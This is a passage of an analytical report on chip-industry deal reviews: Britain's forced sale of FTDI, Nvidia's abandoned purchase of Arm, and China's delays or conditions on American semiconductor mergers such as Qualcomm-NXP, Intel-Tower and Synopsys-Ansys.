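Nexperia might have invested as much as Vishay, since it also sells silicon carbide and gallium nitride transistors, but it had offered to keep that work out of Newport to satisfy the government. It is also unclear how much of Vishay's spending depends on British subsidies, which Nexperia might not have received. However, if Nexperia still owned the Newport plant, the plant would have been caught up in the 2025 dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments over control of the company.

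### FTDI

The last of the four cases, that of Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), is the best documented, because the buyer sued and the judges published much of what officials had told ministers. FTDI designs chips that connect equipment to computers over USB. Fred Dart founded it in Glasgow in 1992, but its managers and researchers have worked from Singapore since the early 2010s. Contractors in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States make its products.

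The founders wanted to diversify their assets, and Barclays ran an international sale. FTDI Holding bought 80.2 percent of the company on 7 December 2021, four weeks before the NSI Act took effect. Five Chinese funds managed by JAC Capital, a state-backed private equity firm, are behind FTDI Holding. Chinese press reports put the price at about $414 million, according to the High Court's judgment in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025).

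The government missed this sale while investigating another one. In 2022 officials heard that a company in Shenzhen was buying FTDI. The caseworker checked the public company register, which showed that FTDI Holding had taken control in December 2021, but she was looking for the Shenzhen buyer. Officials closed the case when the Shenzhen deal fell through. The director of the screening unit learned of the 2021 purchase on 23 May 2023. The government then had six months to call it in, and sent the notice on 22 November, the last possible day.

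In May 2024 the government told FTDI's owners that it was worried about the transfer of British-developed chip technology to China. After officials met in July, it added a second concern, that JAC Capital's control could be used to disrupt critical infrastructure containing FTDI chips. The owners replied that FTDI had very few British customers, couldn't choose where its chips ended up or manipulate them once sold, and had competitors with similar products.

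In October 2024 officials advised Pat McFadden, the responsible minister, to order a sale because of the infrastructure risk alone. They told him that an order based on technology transfer would be "neither necessary nor proportionate". The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation, but McFadden signed the order on 5 November. The UK government's notice, *Acquisition of 80.2% of shares in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2024), gives both risks and lists technology transfer first. Anyone relying on it would conclude that Britain forced the sale partly to stop a leak of technology, although officials thought that risk didn't justify an order. This is a reason for caution about the other three notices, since nobody has published the advice behind them.

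FTDI Holding challenged the order on six grounds. It argued, among other things, that the government had called in the deal too late, had not told it enough to defend itself, and was taking property it had lawfully bought before the Act applied. In July 2025 the High Court dismissed the challenge, after hearing some of the evidence without the company or its lawyers present. The judges agreed with the company on one ground, finding that the reasons in the order were "largely formulaic, uninformative" and fell short of what the Act requires. They still upheld the order because the minister had had sufficient reasons when he made it. They also accepted that conditions on FTDI's management would have reduced the risk, but left the minister to judge whether the reduction was enough because Parliament had given him that job.

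A buyer who wants to overturn an order made on security grounds can expect little help from the courts. A minister who gives poor reasons in public doesn't lose the case as long as the government has better ones on file.

In July 2026 ministers approved the sale of the 80.2 percent stake to Willow Vision, with requirements on payments, communications between the parties and what FTDI does afterwards. The remaining risk comes from FTDI's "past ownership", according to the UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026). Ministers apparently thought that a change of owner would not by itself undo what might have happened under JAC Capital.

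The order preserved little chip-design capability in Britain, because the design work had moved to Singapore a decade before the sale. Any benefit it had was in making the chips inside British equipment more trustworthy. Outsiders can't check whether it did so, because the evidence on how an owner could misuse the chips is secret.

### Late orders and deterred investors

Nexperia had owned all of Newport for 16 months when the order came, and FTDI's owner had held its stake for almost three years, long enough to gain knowledge that a forced sale can't take away. Late orders also weaken the buyer's bargaining position, because everyone knows it has to sell. Nexperia said the Newport decision signalled that Britain was "closed for business".

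Part of this problem is temporary. Both purchases closed before the Act took effect, and ministers can call in deals that old only until January 2027. Newer deals in the sensitive sectors need approval before they close. Where notification is voluntary, the government can call in a deal for up to five years after it closes, as long as it acts within six months of learning of it.

The government answers the wider complaint by pointing to how few deals it intervenes in. In 2025-26 it cleared 95.6 percent of the notifications it reviewed without a detailed assessment, and Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that 98.9 percent of transactions went ahead without intervention. Ministers also cite their latest consultation, in which 78 percent of respondents said they understood what makes a call-in or an order more likely, up from 63 percent in 2023. However, there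 were only 36 respondents, and well over a third of them were law firms, whose work requires them to understand the rules.

Clearance rates can't settle the argument about deterrence, because they leave out bids that were never made. They are also a poor guide to how Chinese investors are treated, since those investors face far more scrutiny than others.

In RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, Dan Spacie notes that the government has called in about 4.4 or 4.5 percent of the notifications it reviewed in each of the last three years. Investors can therefore predict the overall odds of a call-in fairly well, but Spacie worries that they can't tell which technologies ministers will next decide Britain has to control. At Newport, for example, the government looked at the same factory and buyer three times and changed its mind on the third.

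The review process also delays deals. The time officials typically take to accept a compulsory filing, before the review clock starts, rose from seven working days to 11 in a year. A&O Shearman noticed that the government dropped its five-day target for this step the day after publishing the figures. The government also refused a parliamentary committee's request for a fast track for "allied" investors, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*.

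The order hasn't deterred American investment, at least in South Wales. Vishay bought the plant, and KLA, an American maker of chip-inspection equipment, has opened a new site in Newport. These investments are little evidence of the order's effect on Chinese investors, whom it was more likely to deter. Spacie adds that politicians have become more worried about depending on American technology since President Trump's re-election, so ministers may not always consider Vishay's ownership as safe as they did in 2024.

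### New definitions for AI and chips

The UK government has tried to cut unnecessary filings by revising the list of activities that require notification. It consulted on this in 2025 and set out its plans in March 2026 in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. The current definitions stay in force until new legislation replaces them, and that legislation was still to come in late September 2026.

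The AI definition will become narrower. At present it can catch a company that merely uses AI in its business. The first draft excluded firms that use "off-the-shelf" consumer products internally. After lawyers and companies objected that this was still too broad, the government agreed to exclude three more activities:

- routine business use of AI systems that aren't consumer products
- use of AI under licence from another company
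- some of the modifications and tests that businesses carry out when they install a system

The definition should then mainly cover companies that create or modify AI systems. It would probably no longer cover a retailer that runs a customer-service chatbot under licence, but it would still cover a startup that trains its own models. The government also plans to narrow the part on companies that test AI, so that it relates more closely to national security. Some respondents wanted a numerical threshold for computing power, which would have given firms a clear test, but the planned changes don't include one.

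The British government is widening the range of chip technology it covers. Semiconductors will move from the "advanced materials" sector into a category of their own, which will absorb the "computing hardware" sector. It will also cover advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, and more of the work of designing processors and memory. Respondents asked the government to leave out mature technology, but it refused because chips have both military and civilian uses and many other technologies depend on them.

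The earlier orders help explain the refusal. Neither Newport's power chips nor FTDI's USB chips are cutting-edge, so a list limited to advanced chips could have let similar purchases go through without a filing.

The changes may not reduce the government's workload. Macfarlanes' *What's caught and what's not* reports a forecast that compulsory notifications will rise slightly overall, because the rules will cover water companies and more data centres. Linklaters (2026) argues that the definitions are still too broad, and that buyers will keep filing as a precaution and delay everyone else's reviews.

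The new lists would not have covered the Manchester licence either. They apply to purchases of companies, so a university that licenses a chip design to a foreign buyer will still be able to choose whether to tell the government first.

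## Nvidia's abandoned purchase of Arm

The buyers in those four British cases all had Chinese backers. Britain also ran a security review of a much larger chip deal with an American buyer and a Japanese seller. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy the British processor designer Arm from the investment group SoftBank for $40 billion. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022.

Regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union objected mainly that Nvidia would control designs its competitors needed, which is a question for merger control. The British review also considered national security. Unlike in most security reviews, the regulators and the companies argued in public about what the buyer would do, and several years have since passed in which to check their predictions.

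### What Arm sells

Arm designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a device's software, and owns the instruction set they use. For most of its history it sold no chips and, like Imagination, earned its money from licence fees and royalties. Most customers put Arm's designs into their chips unchanged. Others, including Apple and Qualcomm, hold architectural licences and design their own processors.

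By early 2022 Arm's technology was in more than 200 billion chips, according to NVIDIA and SoftBank Group (2022). Constantine Cannon's *FTC seeks to maintain the neutrality of the Switzerland* quotes American officials as saying it was in "nearly every smartphone on the market". Leaving Arm is difficult for a chipmaker because its customers' programmers have to rework software written for Arm's instructions before it will run on a different kind of processor.

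Many of Arm's customers compete with one another, and several compete with Nvidia. They could all rely on Arm because it had no chips of its own to favour. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority, sued to stop the deal, it noted that the industry called Arm "Switzerland".

### Seventeen months of reviews

Nvidia was to pay $12 billion in cash and $21.5 billion in its own shares, plus $1.5 billion in shares for Arm's staff and up to $5 billion more if Arm met financial targets. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the ministry responsible for the British review, sets out these terms in *Proposed acquisition of ARM Limited by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021).

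On 19 April 2021 the British minister Oliver Dowden intervened in the purchase on national security grounds. The NSI Act was not yet in force, so he used the Enterprise Act 2002, under which ministers had let Canyon Bridge buy Imagination. In July the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, reported a "realistic prospect" of substantial harm to competition. On 16 November Dowden's successor, Nadine Dorries, ordered an in-depth review of both competition and security.

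The law required Dorries to accept the CMA's finding on competition and to treat the harm as contrary to the public interest unless national security justified it. She made her own assessment of security, and DCMS's *Proposed acquisition of Arm Ltd by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021) lists five risks. Three followed from weaker competition, which might make products less secure, hold back the secure development of rival instruction sets, and give companies less commercial reason to put security first. Another was that Britain might lose some freedom to build and run defence systems containing Arm's designs.

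The fifth risk was that foreign or domestic regulators might force changes in how Arm's subsidiaries were run, raising doubts about where its designs came from. Dorries's letter names no subsidiary, but Arm China, which Verdict describes as a joint venture with the Chinese private equity firm Hopu, is a plausible candidate because Chinese regulators could have made changes there a condition of approval. The CMA removed its fuller account of the security issues from its *Issues statement* (2021) at the government's request, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were.

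On 2 December the FTC's commissioners voted 4-0 to sue to block the deal. The case is hard to read as a dispute about nationality, because an American regulator was trying to stop an American company from buying a leading foreign technology firm.

The European Commission had opened its own in-depth investigation on 27 October, after finding Nvidia's proposed commitments insufficient. Its concerns were preliminary (European Commission, *Mergers*, 2021). On 25 November it suspended its review deadline while it waited for information (Euronews, 2021). It resumed in January with a new deadline of 25 May (Reuters, *EU antitrust decision on Nvidia's Arm deal set for May 25*, 2022).

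China had the right to review the deal because Arm reportedly sold about $500 million worth of licences and services there in 2019 (Sharecast's *Nvidia asks Chinese regulators for approval of $40bn Arm deal*). Nvidia filed for approval in the spring of 2021, but China's antitrust regulator, SAMR, had still not formally accepted the filing by 22 December, according to MLex's *Nvidia-Arm merger filing in China still awaiting acceptance from SAMR* (2021). The review, which can take up to 180 days, had therefore not begun. Even if SAMR had accepted the filing the next day, the review could have lasted until June 2022, three months after the companies' target for closing.

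This is how far each authority had got when Nvidia and SoftBank ended the deal on 8 February 2022:

| Authority | Position | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| CMA and DCMS, Britain | Initial finding of harm to competition; in-depth review under way | Hearings in February, deadline 2 May |
| European Commission | Preliminary concerns; in-depth review under way | Decision due 25 May |
| FTC, United States | Lawsuit filed | Trial from 9 August |
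| SAMR, China | Filing not yet accepted | None set |

The companies blamed "significant regulatory challenges" when they abandoned the deal, before any of the four authorities had reached a final decision. The CMA had found a "realistic prospect" of harm in its first report, but it never decided whether harm was more likely than not, the higher standard for its in-depth review.

### The theory of withheld designs

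Nvidia and Arm did not sell competing products. The regulators worried instead about foreclosure, in which a company that controls something its rivals need uses it to weaken them. To assess this risk, the CMA asks whether the merged company could do this, whether it would profit from it, and whether competition as a whole would suffer.

The CMA's *NVIDIA* (2021), the first-stage report to Dowden, found that many chipmakers had no good alternative to Arm. Intel and AMD dominated server processors with a different instruction set, x86, which was not then open to other chipmakers. Intel had announced plans to license it, but the CMA understood that customers would have to use Intel's factories. Several companies said that RISC-V, an instruction set anyone may use, would not be a real alternative for at least five to ten years. Dependence was greatest in SmartNICs, advanced network cards that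 take over some of a server's work of moving data. Nearly all SmartNICs, including Intel's, used Arm processors.

Nvidia could have refused to renew a rival's licence or kept Arm's newest designs for itself. Less visibly, it could have raised royalties, delivered new designs late, cut technical help, or steered Arm's research away from what a rival needed. Arm's contracts would have protected customers for a time, mostly for existing designs. One holder of an architectural licence told the CMA that it had no right to later versions of the instruction set once the licence expired. Contracts also cannot specify exactly how much help Arm's engineers must give.

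Arm also sells different designs for different uses. Its Neoverse range is for data centres, so Nvidia could have delayed it without upsetting phone makers.

It is harder to show that Nvidia would have profited from harming Arm's customers. An independent Arm loses royalties whenever a customer sells fewer chips, so it has little reason to harm one. Nvidia would have weighed those lost royalties against the chip sales it won for itself. Arm's royalty is only a small fraction of a server chip's value, and the profit on the finished chip is much larger than the royalty.

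Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arm earns $50 on each server chip that a rival sells, and Nvidia would earn $1,000 on each sale it won instead. Nvidia gives the rival worse designs, and the rival loses 100 sales. Arm then loses 100 × $50 = $5,000. If a share *s* of those customers buys from Nvidia, Nvidia gains 100 × *s* × $1,000. Withholding pays when

*s* × $1,000 > $50, or *s* > 5%.

If ten of the 100 customers switch to Nvidia, it gains $10,000, for a net gain of $5,000. If only three switch, it gains $3,000, for a net loss of $2,000. The CMA kept the real figures confidential but concluded that profits on chips were far larger than Arm's royalties.

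The theory was stronger for SmartNICs than for server processors because it depends on where the lost customers would go. Many server processor customers might have gone back to Intel or AMD, and Nvidia did not yet sell a server processor. Nvidia already sold SmartNICs, its share was growing, and its main competitors all depended on Arm, so it would probably have won far more of the lost sales.

The FTC dealt with the problem of Intel partly by defining the market more narrowly, as Arm-based processors for cloud computing companies. That definition excludes Intel's x86 chips, however many it sells. It is reasonable if cloud companies want something from Arm that they can't get from Intel, such as the low power use and freedom to customise chips that the FTC cited, but less so if they would readily go back to Intel when Arm's designs got worse.

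Regulators also objected that the deal could expose rivals' secrets to Nvidia. Nvidia and Arm said that Arm generally received little sensitive information, but many customers told the CMA that they shared their product plans, intended uses and sales figures with Arm. Nvidia could have used this information to release a similar product first. The FTC expected harm even if Nvidia didn't misuse the information, because customers who no longer trusted Arm would share less of what it needs to support and improve its designs.

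The CMA also worried that Nvidia, which supplied more than 90 percent of the GPUs in data centres, could make them work better with its own Arm-based processors than with anyone else's. Data centre operators would then have had good reason to buy everything from Nvidia.

### The companies' reply

Nvidia and Arm's *Initial Submission* (2021) disputed each step of the case against the deal. The companies said that Nvidia could not shut out Intel and AMD, which held more than 95 percent of the market for server processors, and that long contracts protected Arm's customers.

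On profit, the companies argued that Nvidia would lose licence fees immediately and win extra chip sales much later, if at all, because Arm licenses designs for products that won't go on sale for years. In the invented example, if the $1,000 arrives five years late and Nvidia discounts future money at 10 percent a year, it is worth about $621 today. The share of customers Nvidia must win then rises from 5 percent to about 8, which is still a weak deterrent. But if each lost chip also costs Arm another $150, because angry customers move their other products to RISC-V, the required share is about 32 percent. The companies' case was therefore much better if customers could leave Arm quickly, which the CMA doubted.

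Nvidia and Arm also argued that the complaints came from interested parties. MediaTek, Broadcom and Marvell, which use Arm's finished designs, supported the purchase. The most prominent opponent was Qualcomm, whose own processor designs compete with Arm's, and the companies said it would benefit from a weaker Arm. This argument has some merit, although a company with a lot to lose may also be the best judge of the danger.

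The companies also denied that Arm was strictly neutral to begin with. It had sold some customers early access to designs, charged different customers different prices, and invested in two of them, Ampere and Marvell.

Nvidia offered legally binding promises to license every CPU design, including those by its own engineers, to all of Arm's customers and to protect confidential information. When opponents said nobody could enforce these promises, it proposed a separate licensing company in which it would hold only a passive minority stake. This company would have dealt with unequal licences better than with unequal research, because Nvidia would apparently still have owned the teams that decided what to develop.

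At the first stage of its review, the CMA rejected Nvidia's promises about its conduct because it thought nobody could define them clearly enough or monitor them across so many changing markets. Dorries and the National Cyber Security Centre also found the commitments insufficient to address security concerns.

Nvidia and Arm argued that without the purchase, SoftBank, which wanted to sell Arm, would probably list it on the stock market. Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, said that pressure for short-term profit would "suffocate our ability to invest, expand, move fast and innovate". In their submission, the companies predicted that a listed Arm would cut costs and neglect data centres and personal computers in favour of phones and small connected devices.

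### Nvidia without Arm

SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance, and Nvidia kept a 20-year Arm licence. Nvidia had been developing Grace, an Arm-based server processor, throughout the reviews. The companies had told the CMA that Grace was for "a narrow sliver" of the data-centre market, but it became part of Nvidia's main AI products. One of the best known, on sale since late 2024, connects 36 Grace processors to 72 GPUs in a single rack. Grace uses CPU designs that Arm also sells to other customers. For its successor, Vera, Nvidia created its own CPU design based on Arm's instruction set.

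Nvidia had bought the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2020, so it could now supply the GPU, the processor and the network card together. The CMA had worried about this combination, and Nvidia achieved it as an Arm licensee. But it did not get Arm's royalties, control over Arm's research, or any say in which rivals could use Arm's designs.

The end of the deal did little to limit Nvidia's ability to make processors. Unlike Unigroup, which could not get Micron's factories and engineers without buying the company, Nvidia could license most of what it wanted.

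### Arm on its own

At first, events at Arm matched the companies' warning. Segars left on the day the deal ended, and a month later Arm announced that it would cut up to 15 percent of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. The promises about British jobs that SoftBank made when it bought Arm in 2016 had expired in 2021.

The rest of the forecast was wrong. SoftBank listed Arm on the Nasdaq in New York in September 2023, although British ministers had lobbied for London. The price of $51 a share valued the company at about $54 billion, and SoftBank kept around 90 percent. By mid-2024 Arm's market value had passed $150 billion. Arm also stayed in the data-centre market, where Microsoft and Google followed Amazon by introducing Arm-based server processors in 2023 and 2024.

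Without the boom in AI spending, though, investors might have pushed Arm to make the cuts that Segars feared.

SoftBank may have lost the most, at least on paper. The shares it was due to receive from Nvidia were worth $21.5 billion in September 2020. When Nvidia's market value reached $5 trillion in October 2025, they would have been worth more than $300 billion, well above the value of all of Arm. SoftBank might not have kept the shares that long, since it had sold an earlier Nvidia stake in 2019.

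### Whether Arm stayed neutral

Arm still had disputes with its customers after Nvidia abandoned the purchase. In August 2022 it sued Qualcomm over processor designs that Qualcomm had obtained by buying a startup, Nuvia, for $1.4 billion. Arm argued that Qualcomm needed its permission to use them. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm's own licence covered the chips, and in 2025 the judge dismissed the rest of the claim. Qualcomm has also accused Arm in court of withholding technical material that Qualcomm was entitled to, which Arm denies.

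In March 2026 Arm began selling its own chip, Arm AGI, a processor for AI work in data centres that it developed with Meta, the chip's first customer. The Decoder's *Arm breaks from its licensing-only model with first in-house chip* also lists OpenAI, Cerebras, Cloudflare and Lenovo as partners, and reports that the chip has up to 136 processor cores. The chip competes with the server chips of Arm's own licensees, including Nvidia. In 2025 SoftBank had bought Ampere, which makes Arm-based server processors.

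The regulators' calculation for Nvidia now applies to Arm. If Arm still earns $50 on a customer's server chip and makes $300 on one of its own (again invented numbers), withholding a design is profitable once more than a sixth of the customer's lost sales go to Arm. Arm's incentive is weaker than Nvidia's would have been, and it has more to lose by alarming its licensees because they provide most of its income. But Arm still knows their plans, which the FTC said in 2021 that customers shared because Arm was "a neutral partner, not a rival chipmaker".

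Arm did not need a competition authority's permission for this change. Merger control applies when a company changes hands, and Arm had only started a new line of business. Ordinary competition law still applies, but authorities usually enforce it only after a company has misbehaved. Nvidia and Arm had correctly warned in 2021 that an independent Arm would have no special duty to treat its customers equally, but the promises they offered instead would have needed constant policing.

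Nvidia's growth since 2022 is a better argument for stopping the purchase. Large technology companies now design their own AI chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia, and need CPUs to run alongside them. Meta plans to pair its AI chip with Arm's new processor. If Nvidia owned Arm, Meta would be buying that processor from the company whose GPUs it is trying to replace.

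## Chinese merger reviews of American chip deals

Nvidia gave up on buying Arm before China had started reviewing the deal. Chinese review mattered much more in three other American chip deals, whose contracts expired while the buyers were waiting for approval from SAMR, China's market regulator. SAMR never prohibited any of the three, and a common explanation is that Beijing withheld approval in response to American tariffs and export controls. SAMR approved a fourth deal soon after Washington lifted a ban on selling chip-design software to China.

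| Buyer and target | Price | Outcome | Break fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm and NXP (Netherlands) | $44 billion | Expired 25 July 2018 | $2 billion |
| Applied Materials and Kokusai Electric (Japan) | $2.2 billion, later $3.5 billion | Expired 19 March 2021 | $154 million |
| Intel and Tower (Israel) | $5.4 billion | Expired 15 August 2023 | $353 million |
| Synopsys and Ansys (United States) | $35 billion | Approved with conditions 14 July 2025 | None |

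### Why China has a say

China's right to review a foreign merger depends on the companies' sales, and the thresholds were lower for the three failed deals than they are today. According to Mondaq, companies needed approval if their combined worldwide sales exceeded 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) and at least two of them each sold more than 400 million yuan (about $62 million) in China. Tower had revenue of about $1.5 billion in 2021, so it would have met the threshold for sales in China if about 4 percent of its sales were there.

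Buyers could in theory close a deal without China's approval, but few large chip companies can risk a fight with the Chinese government. Qualcomm got about two-thirds of its revenue from China at the time, counting phones that factories there assembled for export.

In January 2024 China doubled its 400 million yuan merger review threshold. O'Melveny's *China's SAMR Tests Its 'Call In' Power in Synopsys/Ansys* (2024) suggests the increase was meant to free staff to call in smaller deals that might restrict competition.

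### How a deal runs out of time

Qualcomm signed its contract with NXP in October 2016, and by January 2018 it had eight of the nine approvals it needed (Semiconductor Today, 2018). In April 2018 China's commerce ministry, which still ran merger reviews, asked the companies to withdraw and resubmit their filing. Resubmitting restarted a review that could last 180 days, but the companies extended their contract by only three months, to 25 July. If any approval was still missing then, Qualcomm agreed to pay NXP the termination fee by nine o'clock the next morning (Qualcomm, 2018).

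Qualcomm and NXP were betting that China would finish its review early. It did not, and Qualcomm had to pay NXP a termination fee. The regulator was still within its own time limit and had issued no decision that Qualcomm could challenge in court.

Qualcomm and NXP could have extended the contract again, so the collapse was partly their choice. But while a review lasts, the target's staff and customers face uncertainty, and the buyer has to keep its financing ready. In *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, McDermott doubts that another extension would have helped while the trade dispute continued.

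Since 2022, SAMR has been able to pause the review clock instead of asking the companies to refile. It paused the clock for 17 months in a Japanese air cargo merger, according to Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus*.

### Four tests for retaliation

Retaliation is a measure that a government takes against another country's firms because of something that country did. It depends on motive, which governments seldom admit. Four kinds of evidence can help:

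- timing: whether the measure came soon after an action by the other country
- the reason given: whether the regulator gave one that outsiders can check
- other regulators: whether authorities elsewhere saw the same problem
- bargaining: whether the government offered to drop the measure in return for something that has nothing to do with competition

Timing is the weakest of these signs that a review is political, because the United States and China have taken so many measures against each other since 2018 that almost any date falls near one. Bargaining over a case is the strongest sign, because a real competition problem doesn't go away when tariffs fall. Even so, a government may open a case for honest reasons and later find it useful in negotiations.

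### Qualcomm and NXP

In March 2018 President Trump blocked the chip company Broadcom from taking over Qualcomm, and in April Washington barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts. Press reports suggested that Qualcomm was close to settling the competition issues in China's merger review. According to McDermott, the review then ran into difficulty after the United States threatened large new tariffs in early July.

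SAMR said that Qualcomm's proposals had not solved the competition problems with its purchase of NXP. The purchase did raise real problems, because Qualcomm led the market in phone modems and NXP was strong in the short-range radio chips behind contactless payments and travel cards, so the merged company could have tied one to the other. The European Commission had required commitments before approving the purchase, but the American FTC cleared it without asking for more information. McDermott thinks this was the first time that China failed to approve a global deal that the other authorities had cleared.

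Evidence that Chinese merger approvals were part of trade bargaining came on 1 December 2018, after Trump and President Xi Jinping had dinner in Buenos Aires. The White House announced a truce in which the United States would keep tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods at 10 percent instead of raising them to 25 percent. It also said Xi was "open to approving the previously unapproved Qualcomm-NXP deal". Qualcomm replied that the contract had expired and that it "considers the matter closed", according to Fortune (2018).

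Xi's remark is hard to reconcile with a purely legal objection, since nobody had submitted new proposals for SAMR to assess. However, it comes from an American summary of a private dinner, and China gave up nothing by making the offer, because the deal had ended four months earlier. The remark is fairly clear evidence that China's leaders thought they could decide the outcome, but weaker evidence that they had ordered the delay in July.

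### Kokusai and Tower

Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip equipment, agreed in 2019 to buy Kokusai Electric from the investment firm KKR. Kokusai makes machines that deposit thin films on many wafers at once. The contract expired in March 2021, and Applied Materials (2021) said only that it had received no confirmation of timely approval from China.

The evidence for retaliation is little more than timing. Three months earlier, Washington had put China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, on its Entity List. SAMR gave no public reason, and there is no sign that China offered the approval in a negotiation. Comparing SAMR's handling of the purchase with that of the American authorities doesn't help, because it did not need clearance from the US Justice Department, according to a Reuters report relayed by ElectronicsB2B. The department had forced Applied to drop a merger with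 Tokyo Electron in 2015.

Concern about losing supplies would explain the Chinese regulator's silence at least as well. Chinese chipmakers bought Kokusai's machines, and the US government could have cut them off more easily if an American company had owned Kokusai.

The Tower case looks more political, mainly because the deal raised no obvious competition problem. Tower makes analogue and radio chips for outside customers on older production lines, while Intel mostly made its own advanced processors and had only begun to build a contract manufacturing business. The United States introduced broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, eight months after the two companies signed their deal.

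Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, went to China in July 2023 to ask for approval to buy Tower Semiconductor. That month Beijing restricted exports of two metals used in chips. The Associated Press linked the missing approval to American export controls and wrote that SAMR "appears to have dragged its feet" on American mergers. Tower's *Tower Announces Termination of Intel Acquisition Agreement* (2023) reports that the companies had received "no indications" about the approval by the deadline. SAMR never explained why it had not approved the deal, and China does not seem to have traded the approval for anything.

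### Synopsys and Ansys

Synopsys sells software that engineers use to design chips, and Ansys sells software that simulates how products behave, including how much power a chip will use. Their merger was below the sales thresholds for mandatory filing in China, but SAMR, the Chinese market regulator, told Synopsys in May 2024 that it had to file. The law firm O'Melveny calls this the first published case in which SAMR required a filing for a below-threshold merger between two foreign companies. Chinese competitors and customers had reportedly complained that the merged company might force customers to buy products in bundles, and that American export controls could interrupt supply.

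In late May 2025 Washington ordered Synopsys and its main rivals to stop selling chip-design software to China. It lifted the ban in early July as part of a truce that also covered Chinese rare earths. SAMR approved Synopsys's merger with Ansys on 14 July. Reuters reported in *China gives conditional nod to Synopsys-Ansys deal, removing last major hurdle* (2025) that every other jurisdiction had already cleared the merger and that its deadline was the next day, though the contract allowed an extension to January 2026.

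The sequence suggests that China held back its approval until the software ban ended, but SAMR reviews can evidently take a long time without a dispute with Washington. This review took 12 months, compared with 20 for a grain merger and 22 for the air cargo deal between two Japanese companies.

SAMR found that the merged Synopsys and Ansys would hold up to 70 to 75 percent of some markets. The European Commission's *Commission approves Synopsys' acquisition of Ansys subject to conditions* describes similar concerns about optics, photonics and chip-design software. According to Synopsys (2025), it sold its optics business and Ansys's power-analysis software to the American company Keysight because regulators had decided that the sales were necessary.

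SAMR went further than the Europeans on supply when it approved Synopsys's purchase of Ansys. It set eight conditions, according to Caixin Global (2025). Synopsys must honour its existing Chinese contracts, supply its chip-design software on fair terms, keep it compatible with other companies' tools and refrain from bundling. Bloomberg's *Synopsys Set to Close $35 Billion Ansys Deal After China’s Nod* (2025) reports that Synopsys also can't refuse a customer who wants to renew. These obligations last at least ten years, and SAMR has kept one condition entirely secret.

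### What the failed deals changed

NXP's shareholders lost Qualcomm's cash offer of $127.50 a share, and the share price fell below $100 after the merger contract expired. It had risen to about $228 by the end of 2021, but the main index of American-listed chip companies nearly tripled over the same period, so shareholders would have done better by taking the cash and buying the index. NXP remained one of the largest makers of chips for cars. It bought Marvell's Wi-Fi business for $1.76 billion in 2019 and has since taken stakes in new factories in Dresden and Singapore.

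KKR listed Kokusai in Tokyo in October 2023 at a value of about $2.8 billion. This was less than Applied's last offer in dollars but more in yen, because the yen had weakened sharply. Kokusai's market value more than doubled within a year, and the company opened a new factory in Toyama in 2024.

Tower's American shares fell more than 9 percent when Intel's deal to buy it ended, and the company received a break fee larger than its 2022 profit. Its older production lines then proved well suited to silicon photonics, chips that move data as light. Demand from AI data centres pushed the shares to more than twice Intel's offer of $53 a share by the end of 2025, and Tower committed $650 million to extra capacity.

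The buyers mostly returned the money to shareholders. Qualcomm (2018) announced a $30 billion share buyback along with the end of the NXP deal, and TechNode's *Xi Open to Approving Qualcomm-NXP Deal if Presented Again* (2018) reported that Qualcomm had spent $22.6 billion by that December. Applied authorised a $7.5 billion buyback three days after its contract expired, according to Applied Materials' *Applied’s Board of Directors Supplements Stock Buyback Program* (2021).

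Qualcomm then built a car-chip business through its own development and smaller purchases. That business brought in almost $4 billion in the 2025 financial year, a little over half of what NXP earns from carmakers. The delay set Qualcomm back several years in that market but didn't keep the company out.

Intel (2023) said it would continue with its plans for contract manufacturing. Three weeks later it agreed to make chips for Tower at a factory in New Mexico, where Tower would install up to $300 million of its own equipment. Intel's manufacturing arm lost more than $13 billion in 2024. Buying Tower, which had annual sales of about $1.4 billion, could have given Intel experience with outside customers but would have made little difference to losses on that scale.

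No Chinese company acquired anything when these deals failed, but three of China's suppliers remained outside American ownership. This probably benefited Kokusai's Chinese customers somewhat.

### The Mellanox and Autotalks cases

SAMR can also revisit a deal after it closes. In April 2020 it approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of equipment that links processors together, with seven conditions, two of them secret. According to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026), the public conditions bar Nvidia from forcing customers to buy products together. They also require it to keep supplying China on fair and non-discriminatory terms and to keep its products compatible with rivals' equipment.

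On 9 December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip export controls, China's market regulator, SAMR, announced that it was investigating whether Nvidia had broken competition law and the conditions set on its 2020 purchase of Mellanox. Nvidia's shares lost about $89 billion in value that day, Fortune (2024) reported. In September 2025, SAMR issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had done so, while American and Chinese officials were negotiating over tariffs in Madrid, according to Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025).

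Nvidia has said in regulatory filings that the findings concern its compliance with American export controls, which limit it to selling weaker chips in China. If so, Nvidia had no lawful way to satisfy both governments. A promise to supply Chinese customers on equal terms gives SAMR a possible case against the company each time the US tightens its export controls. Synopsys has made similar promises and could face the same problem.

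The law allows a fine of up to 10 percent of the previous year's revenue. Caixin Global (2025) points to a 2015 case in which China based Qualcomm's fine on its Chinese sales alone. If China did the same with Nvidia, the maximum fine would be $580 million, based on Chinese revenue of $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. Nvidia could easily pay that, so keeping the case open is probably more useful to Beijing than collecting the fine.

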